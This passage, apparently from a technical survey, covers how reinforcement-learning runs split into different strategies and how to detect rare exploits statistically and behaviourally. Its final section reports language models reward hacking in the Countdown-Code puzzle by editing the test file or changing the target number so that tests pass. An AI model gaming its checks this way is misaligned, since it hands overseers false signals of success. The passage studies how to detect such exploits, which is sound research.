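Tanaka and Mahmood point out that the range from one standard deviation below the average to one above it misses this peak completely. Some algebra shows that the problem is general. If a share p of the runs score 0 and the rest all score M, then

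average = (1 − p)M and standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × M.

The lower end of the range is above 0 whenever fewer than half of the runs return 0. For example, if 30% of runs return 0 and the rest return 800, the range is 193 to 927. Likewise, if a minority of runs find an exploit and form a tight group at the top, the upper end of the range is below their returns.

In this study, a run's performance is its average return over all episodes of training. A run that masters a task halfway through gets about half the score of one that masters it immediately, although their final policies may be equally good. On 21 tasks, the gap between PPO's 5th and 95th percentiles averaged 29% of the possible range when measured over all of training and 33% when measured over only the last 100,000 steps. Since the gap didn't shrink by the end, differences in when runs learned the task probably can't explain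 most of the variation.

The researchers propose this distance between percentiles as a standard measure of variation. It would miss an exploit that appeared in fewer than 5% of runs. They also propose a chart that draws every run's learning curve faintly and highlights the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The chart keeps unusual runs at both ends visible and shows whether a low-scoring run stayed flat or was still improving.

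The less common runs in a split can also be the better ones. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. After 100,000 steps, most agents had returns near −450, some were near −250, and the average was about −425. If the returns in each group were tightly clustered, about one agent in eight would be in the better group.

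A small group of runs might have high returns because they found an exploit, or because they learned a decent policy and the others had not yet done so. Patterson and colleagues use this split to show that the average doesn't describe a typical agent, but they don't say what caused the split.

The researchers do describe what some low-scoring DQN agents did on other tasks. In Lunar Lander, some flew away and kept losing points until the episode reached its time limit. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few always jumped straight into the cliff. The researchers therefore object to using the interquartile mean on a single task, since dropping the lowest quarter of the runs may hide a serious weakness of the algorithm. The interquartile mean also drops the highest quarter, so it could hide runs that found an exploit.

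A later paper by largely the same team, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), reports 250 runs of DQN on Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and 30% around 250. The researchers attribute the lower group to catastrophic failure, meaning that the agent did no better than a random policy. These figures imply an average of about 89, which suggests a mediocre agent, though most runs were much worse or much better.

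The score here is the average return over all the episodes a run completed in 100,000 steps, so runs that learn late look like failures. Suppose a run balances the pole for 20 steps per episode during the first 90,000 steps and for 500 steps per episode after that. It completes 4,500 bad episodes and only 20 good ones, so its average is about 22, which would put it in the lower peak even though its final policy was excellent. The lower group may therefore include a few runs that learned near the end.

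On Puddle World, another of their tasks, DQN's returns always had one peak near −600 and another near −200. Smaller learning steps increased the share of runs in the better group but did not improve the best returns. In the mixture model, they changed q and left D about the same. A researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that every policy had improved a little. The researchers don't explain what separated the two groups.

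### Splits within one trained agent

The groups in a histogram of game scores may not correspond to different training runs, because a trained agent often scores differently from one game to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated this variation from the variation between agents. They trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games, then had every trained agent play 100 games.

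Individual agents trained with the algorithm A2C on Q*bert had score distributions with two peaks. The average over all games was 2,425, one of the least common scores. The two other algorithms didn't produce this pattern, so the researchers concluded that Q*bert was probably not the cause. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when the researchers combined the scores of all ten agents, so the agents must have differed from one another.

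Most papers average each run's episodes before comparing runs, which hides splits within a run. If ten agents each score 1,000 in half their games and 4,000 in the other half, every run averages about 2,500, and a histogram of the ten averages has one narrow peak. The averaging would also hide an exploit that works only from some starting positions. Differences between runs, like those on Space Invaders, remain visible.

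Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of scores for several seeds, with many games per agent. Extra games take little compute because they require no further training. The researchers did not investigate what the agents did differently in the high-scoring and low-scoring games, so the cause of both patterns remains unknown.

### How many splits came from exploits

The table collects the clearest splits between runs from these papers and from the critiques of 2018 to 2021.

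| Task and algorithm | Runs | Source | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum-swingup, PPO | 100 | Tanaka and Mahmood | Failed runs |
| Cartpole, DQN | 250 | Patterson and colleagues, 2024 | Failed runs |
| Walker, DRQv2 | 40 | Bjorck and colleagues | Failed runs |
| Mountain Car, DQN | 1,000 | Patterson and colleagues, 2023 | None |
| Puddle World, DQN | 250 | Patterson and colleagues, 2024 | None |
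| Space Invaders | 10 | Clary and colleagues | None |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 42 | Colas and colleagues | None |
| Hero, DER | 100 | Agarwal and colleagues | None |

Researchers attributed three of the eight splits to failure and none to an exploit. The other five have no reported cause. Irpan's pendulum experiment, in which three of ten runs did not work, could count as a fourth case of failure.

This is weak evidence that exploits rarely cause splits, because researchers can detect a failed run from returns alone, but not an exploit. The discussions of these eight splits don't describe how the agents in the higher peak behaved. The evidence for failure also varies in strength. Bjorck and colleagues traced the failed walkers to a fault in training, whereas the explanations for pendulum-swingup and Cartpole rest mainly on how low the scores were.

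One result from 2021 may be an exploit. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) used automated search to choose the settings of algorithms that learn a model of the environment and plan with it. One of the tuned agents was so successful that the simulator broke down. A blog post about the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), also describes the breakdown and mentions a warning that the simulation had become unstable.

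The agent may have earned its return through physically impossible movement, which would be an exploit. Or it may have learned to run normally, but so fast that the simulator could no longer calculate the motion accurately. The simulation could break down in either case, so a breakdown doesn't show that the high return came from an exploit. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much of the return the agent earned before the simulation became unstable, and how it was moving at the time.

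Even a verified exploit would not add to the count in the table, because the unusual agent came from a search over different settings and a split between seeds requires runs with the same settings. The result still suggests that a search for the highest return could select for exploits, if any of the settings make them more likely.

### Different behavior without a split

Conversely, policies can behave differently but have the same return. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found examples in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, while studying why an agent's performance can change suddenly during training. They took policies saved from runs of TD3, SAC and PPO, applied one more training update to each using a random batch of experience, and measured the updated policy's return. They did this 1,000 times for each saved policy, starting from the saved version each time.

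The results form the "post-update return distribution." Its standard deviation measures how much one small change to the network's weights can affect the return, which is different from the spread between seeds or between episodes. The table shows four pairs of policies whose average returns after an update were almost the same.

| Body and algorithm | Average return | Standard deviation | Gait |
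|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 5,152 | 442 | Stays close to the ground |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 5,142 | 2,042 | Often tips up into the air and eventually falls |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,713 | 117 | Upright and balanced |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,721 | 820 | Curved and unstable, eventually trips |
| Ant (four legs), SAC | 2,548 | 536 | Less prone to flipping over |
| Ant (four legs), SAC | 2,609 | 1,659 | Moves too fast to guard against flipping over |
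| Walker (two legs), TD3 | 2,241 | 94 | More upright |
| Walker (two legs), TD3 | 2,229 | 922 | Leans backward and can fall at the end |

The two HalfCheetah policies differ by 10 points in average return, so they would fall in the same bar of almost any histogram. The main danger for this body is flipping onto its back and getting stuck, which the low gait avoids and the other gait risks. Neither gait is an exploit, since both cheetahs run. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the table can't show how common such differences are.

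To see how the unstable policies failed, Rahn and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful episodes from slightly different versions of the same policy. In nearly every pair, the two versions earned reward at almost the same rate until one made a sudden misstep. A failing walker usually fell, which ended the episode, while a failing cheetah got stuck but sometimes recovered. A low return from such a policy can therefore come from one bad moment in an otherwise successful gait, and only the sequence of rewards or a replay would show this.

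Their other experiment gives some indirect evidence that different runs learn different behavior. They gradually changed the weights of one policy into those of another and evaluated the policies in between. The return rarely collapsed between two policies from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but it collapsed much more often between policies from different runs. The researchers conjecture that each run specializes in its own family of behaviors.

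That conjecture needs behavioral evidence. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two runs could learn identical gaits with differently arranged weights. Averaging those weights could then produce a useless policy. Watching the agents, or comparing their movements numerically, would test the conjecture more directly.

Research on language models has found splits that the training objective doesn't show. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this with 80 seeds. With one mixture, the models divided into a group that answered in the required format and a group that scored near 0 because it didn't. The dip test confirmed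 two peaks in the models' loss (a measure of prediction error) on these questions. But the loss on the training data as a whole, which training is meant to reduce, had one smooth peak.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues could tell from a model's score which strategy it had learned. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and a rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. A model that followed the grammatical rule would score 100%, and one that followed word order would score 0%. In one configuration of larger models, most of the 80 seeds reached 100% and some scored 0%. They could interpret this split because they had designed the test to separate the two rules, whereas reward functions are usually not designed to separate strategies.

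Failed runs can split the returns even when no run has found an exploit, as apparently happened on pendulum-swingup. When runs do find an exploit, the distribution of returns can still have a single peak if the exploit earns about as much as the intended behavior, if too few runs find it, or if every run does.

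## How many runs it takes to see a rare strategy

If an exploit appears in only a few runs, a small sample may include none of them. The calculations below assume that runs of a given configuration are independent and that each has the same chance p of ending with the exploit.

### The chance of catching one

A single run misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one exploit-finding run is therefore

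1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is roughly 3/p.

| Share of runs that find the exploit | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |

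If an exploit appears in one run in ten, a researcher who does five runs, a common number in 2017 papers, will miss it more often than not. The researcher may also want to see the exploit twice before treating it as a tendency of the algorithm rather than an accident. The chance of seeing it at least twice is only 26% in ten runs, and raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs.

These are the chances that the sample contains the exploit. Someone still has to notice it. If a researcher trains 100 policies but replays only 5, chosen at random, n is 5.

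### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher has checked all n runs and found no exploit. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 63% for three runs, 45% for five, 26% for ten, 10% for 30 and 3% for 100. Five runs without the exploit are thus compatible with an algorithm that finds it in almost half of its runs. The bound applies only to the configuration that produced the runs, because a new setting could change the share of runs that find the exploit, as the learning step changed the share of better runs on Puddle World.

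Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge a similar limit for their percentile measure. Its accuracy depends on the number of runs, so it is less useful when each run is very expensive, as with large language models.

### Why enough runs for an average can be too few

By the power formula given earlier, four runs of each algorithm are enough to detect a difference of two standard deviations between their average returns. But if an exploit appears in 10% of an algorithm's runs, four runs will miss it about 66% of the time. A larger improvement in returns can be detected with fewer runs, but it doesn't make the exploit more common.

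The 2024 benchmark paper by Patterson and colleagues contains a real case of this mismatch. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting to establish the correct ranking on each task, then resampled these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that used fewer seeds. On Cartpole, papers with three runs ranked the algorithms wrongly only 7% of the time, and papers with ten runs almost never did. Yet 30% of DQN's runs on Cartpole, with its default settings, were in the group near 250, and three runs would miss that group entirely 34% of the time (0.7³). (The simulated papers tuned the settings first, so their DQN runs may have split in different proportions.)

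Even when three runs include at least one from the better group, their average can mislead. If every run scores either 20 or 250, the average of three is 20 in 34% of samples, 97 in 44%, 173 in 19% and 250 in 3%. In nearly two thirds of samples, the average is far from the score of any run.

Comparing averages is also an inefficient way to discover an exploit. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, exploit-finding runs scored 700 points more on average than upright ones. An algorithm that finds the exploit in a tenth of its runs therefore averages only 70 points more than one that never finds it. Detecting that difference would take about 360 runs of each algorithm, whereas 29 runs of the first algorithm give a 95% chance that at least one finds the exploit.

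### Reporting the best run

If an exploit always scores higher than the intended behavior, the best of n runs is an exploit whenever at least one run learns one. With p = 10%, the best of ten runs is an exploit 65% of the time. A reader would see an exploit in most papers that show the best of ten runs, although nine runs in ten learn the intended behavior.

Averaging the best few runs weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With the same p, exploits make up on average 46% of the best two runs out of ten and 20% of the best five. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that selecting the top N trials was "not uncommon" and warned that it could mislead by inflating the returns. Selection can also change which strategy a paper reports on.

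Picking the best run can often select an exploit even if exploits don't always outscore other runs. In the HalfCheetah example, the two groups' scores overlap, and the best of ten runs is an exploit a little over half the time. Searching over settings has the same effect. If a researcher tries 50 settings with one run each, and each run has a 2% chance of finding a high-scoring exploit, the best run is an exploit 64% of the time.

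Selecting the best run makes an exploit less likely to be seen if it scores below the intended behavior. For example, if a HalfCheetah that slides on its back moves more slowly than one that runs, the best of ten training runs would show sliding only if all ten did.

### Testing for two groups

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced the dip test mentioned earlier. It starts from the curve F(x), the share of runs with a return of at most x. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With G standing for any curve of that shape, the definition is

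dip = the smallest possible value, over all one-peak curves G, of the largest gap |F(x) − G(x)|.

Software calculates the p-value by comparing the dip with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan conjectured that, in large samples, the uniform distribution is the one-peak distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks. The standard table of dip quantiles was computed from about a million simulated samples for each sample size, according to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012).

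MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout, proves that the dip can never exceed 1/4 (or 0.2 with five runs). It also proves that three different returns always give a dip of 1/6, so the test needs at least four runs. If the returns take only two values, and k of the n runs have the rarer one, the handout proves that the dip is at least k/(2n). Two very tight groups of returns give a dip of about that size.

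With 100 runs, the dip must exceed 0.0471 to be significant at the 10% level. *p-values for the dip test*, by the software's maintainer, Maechler, confirms this value. The threshold is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so for n runs it is about 0.471/√n. For k/(2n) to exceed this, the smaller group must contain at least about 0.94 × √n runs. The number of such runs in a sample follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of reaching that minimum and therefore the test's approximate power.

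The other common method fits two models to the returns and compares them. One model is a single bell curve, and the other is a mixture of two. The mixture always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to charge for them:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln n − 2 × ln(likelihood).

The likelihood measures how probable the observed returns are under the fitted model, and the model with the lower BIC wins. A single bell curve has two parameters, its average and standard deviation. A mixture has four: two averages, a shared standard deviation and the share of runs in the smaller group. (If each group has its own standard deviation, one curve can shrink onto a single run, and the likelihood grows without limit.) The mixture therefore wins if it raises 2 × ln(likelihood) by more than 2 × ln n. For two groups that don't overlap,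 this happens when

n × [ln(total variance / variance within groups) + 2q ln q + 2(1 − q) ln(1 − q)] > 2 ln n,

where q is the share of runs in the smaller group. If that share is a tenth, the gap between the groups must be about 4.8 within-group standard deviations with ten runs, 3.9 with 30 and 3.5 with 100.

The next table gives the power of both methods in the easiest case, when the returns within each group are nearly identical. The mixture is then selected whenever the sample contains both kinds of run.

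| Runs | Smallest group the dip test can detect | Dip test, p = 10% | Dip test, p = 30% | Mixture by BIC, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 runs | 8% | 44% | 41% |
| 10 | 3 runs | 7% | 62% | 65% |
| 30 | 6 runs | 7% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 10 runs | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |

With fewer than 100 runs, the dip test is nearly useless for detecting a strategy that one run in ten finds. The scaled threshold is least accurate for small samples, and MIT's *Dip Handout II* adds a correction that grows as samples get smaller. For five runs the scaled threshold is 0.21, but the true threshold must be below 0.2, the largest dip that five runs can produce. A tight split into two and three runs reaches 0.2, so it is counted as significant in the table. If the scaled threshold is also too high for 10 and 30 runs, those rows may understate the test's power.

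The BIC column looks much better, partly because a mixture can treat one distant run as its own group. This also makes false alarms more likely. With five runs from a single bell curve, the mixture scores better in at least a fifth of samples just by splitting off the highest or lowest run. It often scores better with larger samples too if the returns have one peak and a long tail, because two bell curves can fit a lopsided distribution better than one. Tanaka and Mahmood found such returns on many tasks, so a better score for the mixture is a reason to look at the runs but doesn't establish that there are two strategies.

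When the groups overlap, these methods all need many more runs. In *Performance of Modality Tests on the Existence of Bimodality*, Shah, Akbar and Nawaz applied four tests, including the dip, to 5,000 simulated samples from each of several mixtures. In one mixture, 60% of the values came from a bell curve and 40% from a much narrower one centered one standard deviation away. With 60 values per sample, the tests detected the second peak only 2.4% to 11.6% of the time. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, a simulation study from psychology, found that the distance between two groups always affected detection more than their relative size. An exploit that earns only slightly more than the intended behavior is therefore hard to find from returns, even if many runs use it.

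### Twenty runs from plot to verdict

In an invented example, a simulated arm carries blocks from a table to a tray and earns 10 points whenever a sensor at the edge of the tray registers a block. Each episode lasts 200 seconds. A researcher trains 20 runs and averages each final policy's return over 100 episodes.

She starts by listing every run. The average is 211, with a standard deviation of 54, and the interquartile mean is 194.

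| Range | Returns |
|---|---|
| 160–179 | 163, 167, 171, 176, 179 |
| 180–199 | 182, 185, 187, 190, 192, 194, 197 |
| 200–219 | 201, 204, 208, 213 |
| 220–239 | 221 |
| 240–299 | None |
| 300–319 | 318 |
| 320–339 | 330 |
| 340–359 | 342 |

The returns 221 and 318 are 97 points apart, and no other neighboring returns differ by more than 12. The seventeen runs below this gap average 190, and the three above it average 330. The dip test misses this split because three runs out of 20 give a dip of at most about 0.075, below the threshold of about 0.105. The mixture comparison clearly favors two groups, because the total variance is 12 times the variance within the groups, which makes the left side of the formula about 33, against a penalty of 6.

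Next she calculates the most the intended solution could score. At full speed the arm needs at least 8 seconds to fetch and deliver a block, which allows at most 25 deliveries per episode, or 250 points. All three runs in the top group exceed this, so they can't have reached their scores by delivering blocks one at a time. If they had scored 240, the limit would not have ruled this out, and she would have had to rely on the remaining steps.

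She then replays the top three policies and three from the lower group, which scored 179, 192 and 213. The lower three carry blocks to the tray. The top three deliver a few blocks and then rock one back and forth over the edge, so the sensor registers it repeatedly. If she had replayed only the top three, she would have seen the trick but not known whether the ordinary runs used it too.

Finally, she closes the loophole by counting each block only once, and re-scores all 20 saved policies. She doesn't retrain them, because that would produce new policies and wouldn't show how the old ones got their returns. Only the scoring has changed, so each policy moves as it did before, and the drop in its return is the amount that came from repeated counts.

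| Runs | Original return | Return with each block counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of the lower group | 163 to 221 | 161 to 219 |
| 1 run of the lower group | 208 | 96 |
| 3 runs of the top group | 318, 330, 342 | 48, 55, 41 |

The replay of the run that scored 208 shows that it delivers about nine blocks and spends the rest of the episode rocking one over the edge, more slowly than the top three runs do. Its original return was ordinary, so neither the plot nor either test could have singled it out.

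She judged that four of the 20 runs found the exploit. The 95% interval for the true share is 6% to 44%. With the loophole closed, the average over all 20 runs falls from 211 to about 160.

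## How strategies can be counted across runs

The researcher with the 20 simulated arms replayed some policies and re-scored all of them, and counted four runs that had found an exploit. Researchers have also published versions of both methods, along with two others: measuring behavior directly and having agents from different runs play together. All four methods require the trained policies or recordings of them.

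| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching replays | Recorded episodes and a list of labels | A label for each run | Viewers may disagree |
| Measuring behavior | Logged movements and a choice of features | A position in a grid for each run | Misses anything outside the features |
| Pairing agents | Several runs of a task for two or more agents | A score for every pairing | Shows that two runs clash, but not why |
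| Scoring the intended goal | Each policy's output and a check that training did not use | A second score for each run | Many goals have no cheap check |

### Watching replays

A person watching a replay can notice a behavior that nobody expected, such as a robot hand punching in a nail. Researchers can use the other methods mostly to check for things they have already thought of. To count strategies from replays, they have to watch every run or a random sample, and use the same set of labels throughout. Hiding the returns also helps, because viewers who know that a run scored unusually high may look harder for a trick.

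Having two people label the same runs shows how far the count depends on the viewer. Suppose two people each watch 100 HalfCheetah policies and label them as running or sliding. They agree on 84 runners and 8 sliders, and disagree about the other 8, with each calling 4 of them sliders. They agree 92% of the time, but because sliding is rare, two people who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

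kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, agreement between the two viewers is 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Each viewer labels 12 runs as sliders, but they agree on only 8 of them, and 16 runs got the label from at least one viewer. When a strategy is rare, the number of runs the viewers disagree about can be as large as the number counted as using it.

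### Measuring features of behavior

A feature is a number calculated from a recording, such as the share of steps a HalfCheetah spends upside down. Several features form a behavior vector. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by variation and selection, developed such vectors to search for many different good solutions instead of the single best. Novelty search, an early method of this kind, favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, and the user defines how to measure the difference.

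*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a later method, MAP-Elites, which looks for the best solution at each point of a feature space that the user defines. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes the steps. The algorithm divides the feature space into a grid of equal cells and starts with random solutions. It computes a behavior vector for each new solution and uses the vector to assign the solution to a cell. Each cell keeps only its best solution, the "elite".

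The same grid can count strategies if it records how many runs fall into each cell. MAP-Elites doesn't require that number, so a cell looks the same whether one run reached it or fifty. In an invented set of ten HalfCheetah runs, seven are upside down for 0% to 4% of their steps and three for 93% to 98%. The share of steps spent upside down separates runners from sliders even if all ten runs have the same return.

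Features need to be chosen carefully. The HalfCheetah's angle reading does not reset after a full turn, so a robot that flips over once and then runs upright has a reading near 360 degrees instead of 0, and its average angle would make it look tilted. Counting the steps at which the cosine of the angle is negative avoids this problem, because the cosine is the same after a full turn.

The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. Five intervals for each of two features give 25 cells, but five for each of the eight position readings in the HalfCheetah's observation give 390,625, and almost every one of 100 runs would be alone in its cell. Even with few cells, a boundary can separate similar runs, for example when one is upside down for 39% of its steps, another for 41%, and the boundary is at 40%. "Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space"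 mentions one variant of MAP-Elites that uses irregular cells to handle more features, and another that moves the boundaries to fit the behaviors it finds.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, name the large number of evaluations as a drawback of MAP-Elites. It needs that many because it searches for solutions, whereas sorting 100 existing policies takes only a few episodes of each.

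Vassiliades and Mouret also argue that the best solutions from different cells often share many parameters. If this holds for neural networks, networks with similar weights can behave differently. Reordering a network's hidden units also changes its weights without changing its behavior. Researchers therefore can't compare weights instead of recordings.

The main weakness of features is that someone has to choose them. The share of steps spent upside down reveals sliding, but it would not detect a HalfCheetah that runs upright and gains speed from an error in the simulator. Watching some replays before choosing the features makes it less likely that they will miss a strategy.

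### Pairing agents from different runs

Irpan's laser tag example comes from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two agents move around a small map and shoot light beams. An agent earns a point by hitting its opponent twice, and the opponent returns to a starting position without losing any points. A pair's combined score is therefore the number of successful tags, and two agents that keep meeting score well together.

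Lanctot and colleagues let player 1 from each run play 100 episodes with player 2 from every run and entered the average combined scores in a matrix. The diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of agents that had never met. They called the effect joint policy correlation and measured it as a proportional loss:

loss = (average on the diagonal − average off the diagonal) / average on the diagonal.

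| Task | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, map small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, map small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching two destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

(For small3 the paper lists a loss of 62.5%, but its own averages give 60.7%.)

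The loss was greater on larger maps, where each agent saw a smaller part of its surroundings. It was close to zero in the two other tasks, presumably because the agents didn't have to coordinate. Lanctot and colleagues also published videos of matched and mismatched pairs on two of the maps, so readers can see what the agents do differently.

The researchers also tested a method that trains each agent against a mixture of other policies. On small2, its agents scored 28.20 with their own training partners, compared with 30.44 for ordinary training. With partners from other runs, they scored 26.63, compared with 20.03 for ordinary training. A benchmark table that showed only scores with training partners would have wrongly ranked ordinary training as the better method.

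The clearest case of agents earning equal returns with different strategies comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colors or numbers, and score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each color in order. Because hints are scarce, good players agree on conventions that give a hint extra meaning. Agents usually learn by self-play, in which the same policy controls all the players, so they can settle on any convention that works with copies of themselves.

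Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, first illustrate the problem with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. In self-play, every successful run earns 1 point, whichever of the nine levers it settles on. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs that settle on each lever, two runs drawn at random choose the same one with probability

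p₁² + p₂² + … ,

which is 1/9 when all nine are equally common. The return from self-play is the same however many conventions there are, but the score between runs falls as their number grows.

For Hanabi, the researchers trained 12 models with each of four methods and had every model play 10,000 games with every model from the same method, an evaluation they call cross-play. The base method was SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning approach to the game. Other-play, their own addition to it, shuffles the color labels separately for each player during training, so the agents can't rely on an arbitrary meaning for "blue". A second addition trained the network to predict which cards were playable.

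| Training method | Own partner | Other partners | Other partners, without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods score within 0.16 points of each other in self-play but range from 2.52 to 22.07 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues traced some of the cross-play failures to specific conventions by calculating how often an agent responds to each hint with each action, which is itself a behavior feature. One SAD agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

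The last column of the table makes it possible to estimate how a single unusual model scored with the others. Twelve models form 132 mixed pairs, counting who goes first, and removing one model leaves 110. For SAD with card prediction, the averages with and without the worst model imply that it scored only about half a point on average with its 11 partners. Its self-play score was ordinary, since no model's self-play score can differ from the average of the others by more than about 0.4 points if the published margin of 0.03 is the standard error over the 12 models.

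The same calculation gives about half a point for the worst model trained with other-play alone. Hu and colleagues describe what is presumably this model, which used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the partner's fifth card. This convention survives the shuffling of colors. A list of returns can't reveal a rare strategy like this one, because the model had a normal score even though the other 11 models couldn't use its convention.

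The seed was not the only cause of this incompatibility. The 12 models combined four network designs with three seeds each, so 108 of the 132 mixed pairs also differed in design. A published SAD model that the researchers used in another test scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with models that differed only in the seed. They had picked it for its high cross-play score, so 20.99 is probably better than typical. The conventions also affected scores with human partners, as twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with the SAD model and 15.75 with the best model that used both additions.

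*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) later found the same gap with three players. Its other-play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 when three agents from different runs played together. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) still describes specialized conventions as a common reason agents trained through self-play do poorly with new teammates. How much runs differ also depends on the algorithm. In *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023), separately trained agents of one early Hanabi algorithm, ACHA, failed to cooperate, while those of another, Rainbow, scored decently.

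These researchers measured differences in strategy because they wanted agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and the return from self-play couldn't show whether the agents could do this. Lanctot and colleagues published their matrices in the same year as the first critiques of reproducibility, and pairing agents needs no extra training. The effort of describing behavior is therefore at most part of the reason the critiques reported only returns.

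*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, recommends assessing the diversity of a group of agents with a table of the scores they get when paired with each other. To count strategies, a researcher can sort the table so that runs that play well together are adjacent. If seven of ten runs share one convention and three share another, the sorted table shows a block of seven and a block of three. The average over all pairs would show only that about half of them are compatible.

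Pairing agents from different runs can miss differences in strategy and can also suggest ones that don't exist. Two apple collectors may follow quite different routes and still lose no score when paired, because neither needs the other. A low score may only mean that one agent plays badly. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) set a minimum self-play score to exclude weak agents. They trained 176 policies for the cooperative game Yokai, using eight seeds for each of 22 versions of the same algorithm, and discarded the 11 versions that scored too low.

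In one of the versions Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three runs appear in 36 of the 56 mixed pairs, so a few runs can dominate an average over all pairs. The pairs also aren't independent, so they used each seed in only one pairing within a version to calculate confidence intervals. They found that the distribution of cross-play scores tends to have several peaks, which they gave as a reason to train enough seeds to capture them all. On average, agents from different versions cooperated as well (4.85 points) as agents from different seeds of one version (4.89), though this covers one game and one training method.

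### Scoring the intended goal

In single-agent tasks, researchers can score each policy on a second measure that is closer to what the designers wanted. Training must not use this measure, or the agent might learn to exploit it too. Recent research on language models uses this method to study exploits, which are usually called reward hacking in that field.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds both measures into an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer into one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward, used in training, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

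The researchers trained eight open-weight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two of them learned to hack. They then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 sample answers from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the samples were hacks. Several more models then hacked during reinforcement learning, and two of them did so in over 96% of their answers in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked. These results compare different models, so they don't show how often one model would find the exploit across repeated runs.

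The second score does not show how a model hacked. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in 60.7% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3%, always by changing the test file. Both kinds of answer have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so Khalifa and colleagues had to check which parts of the files had changed to tell the strategies apart.

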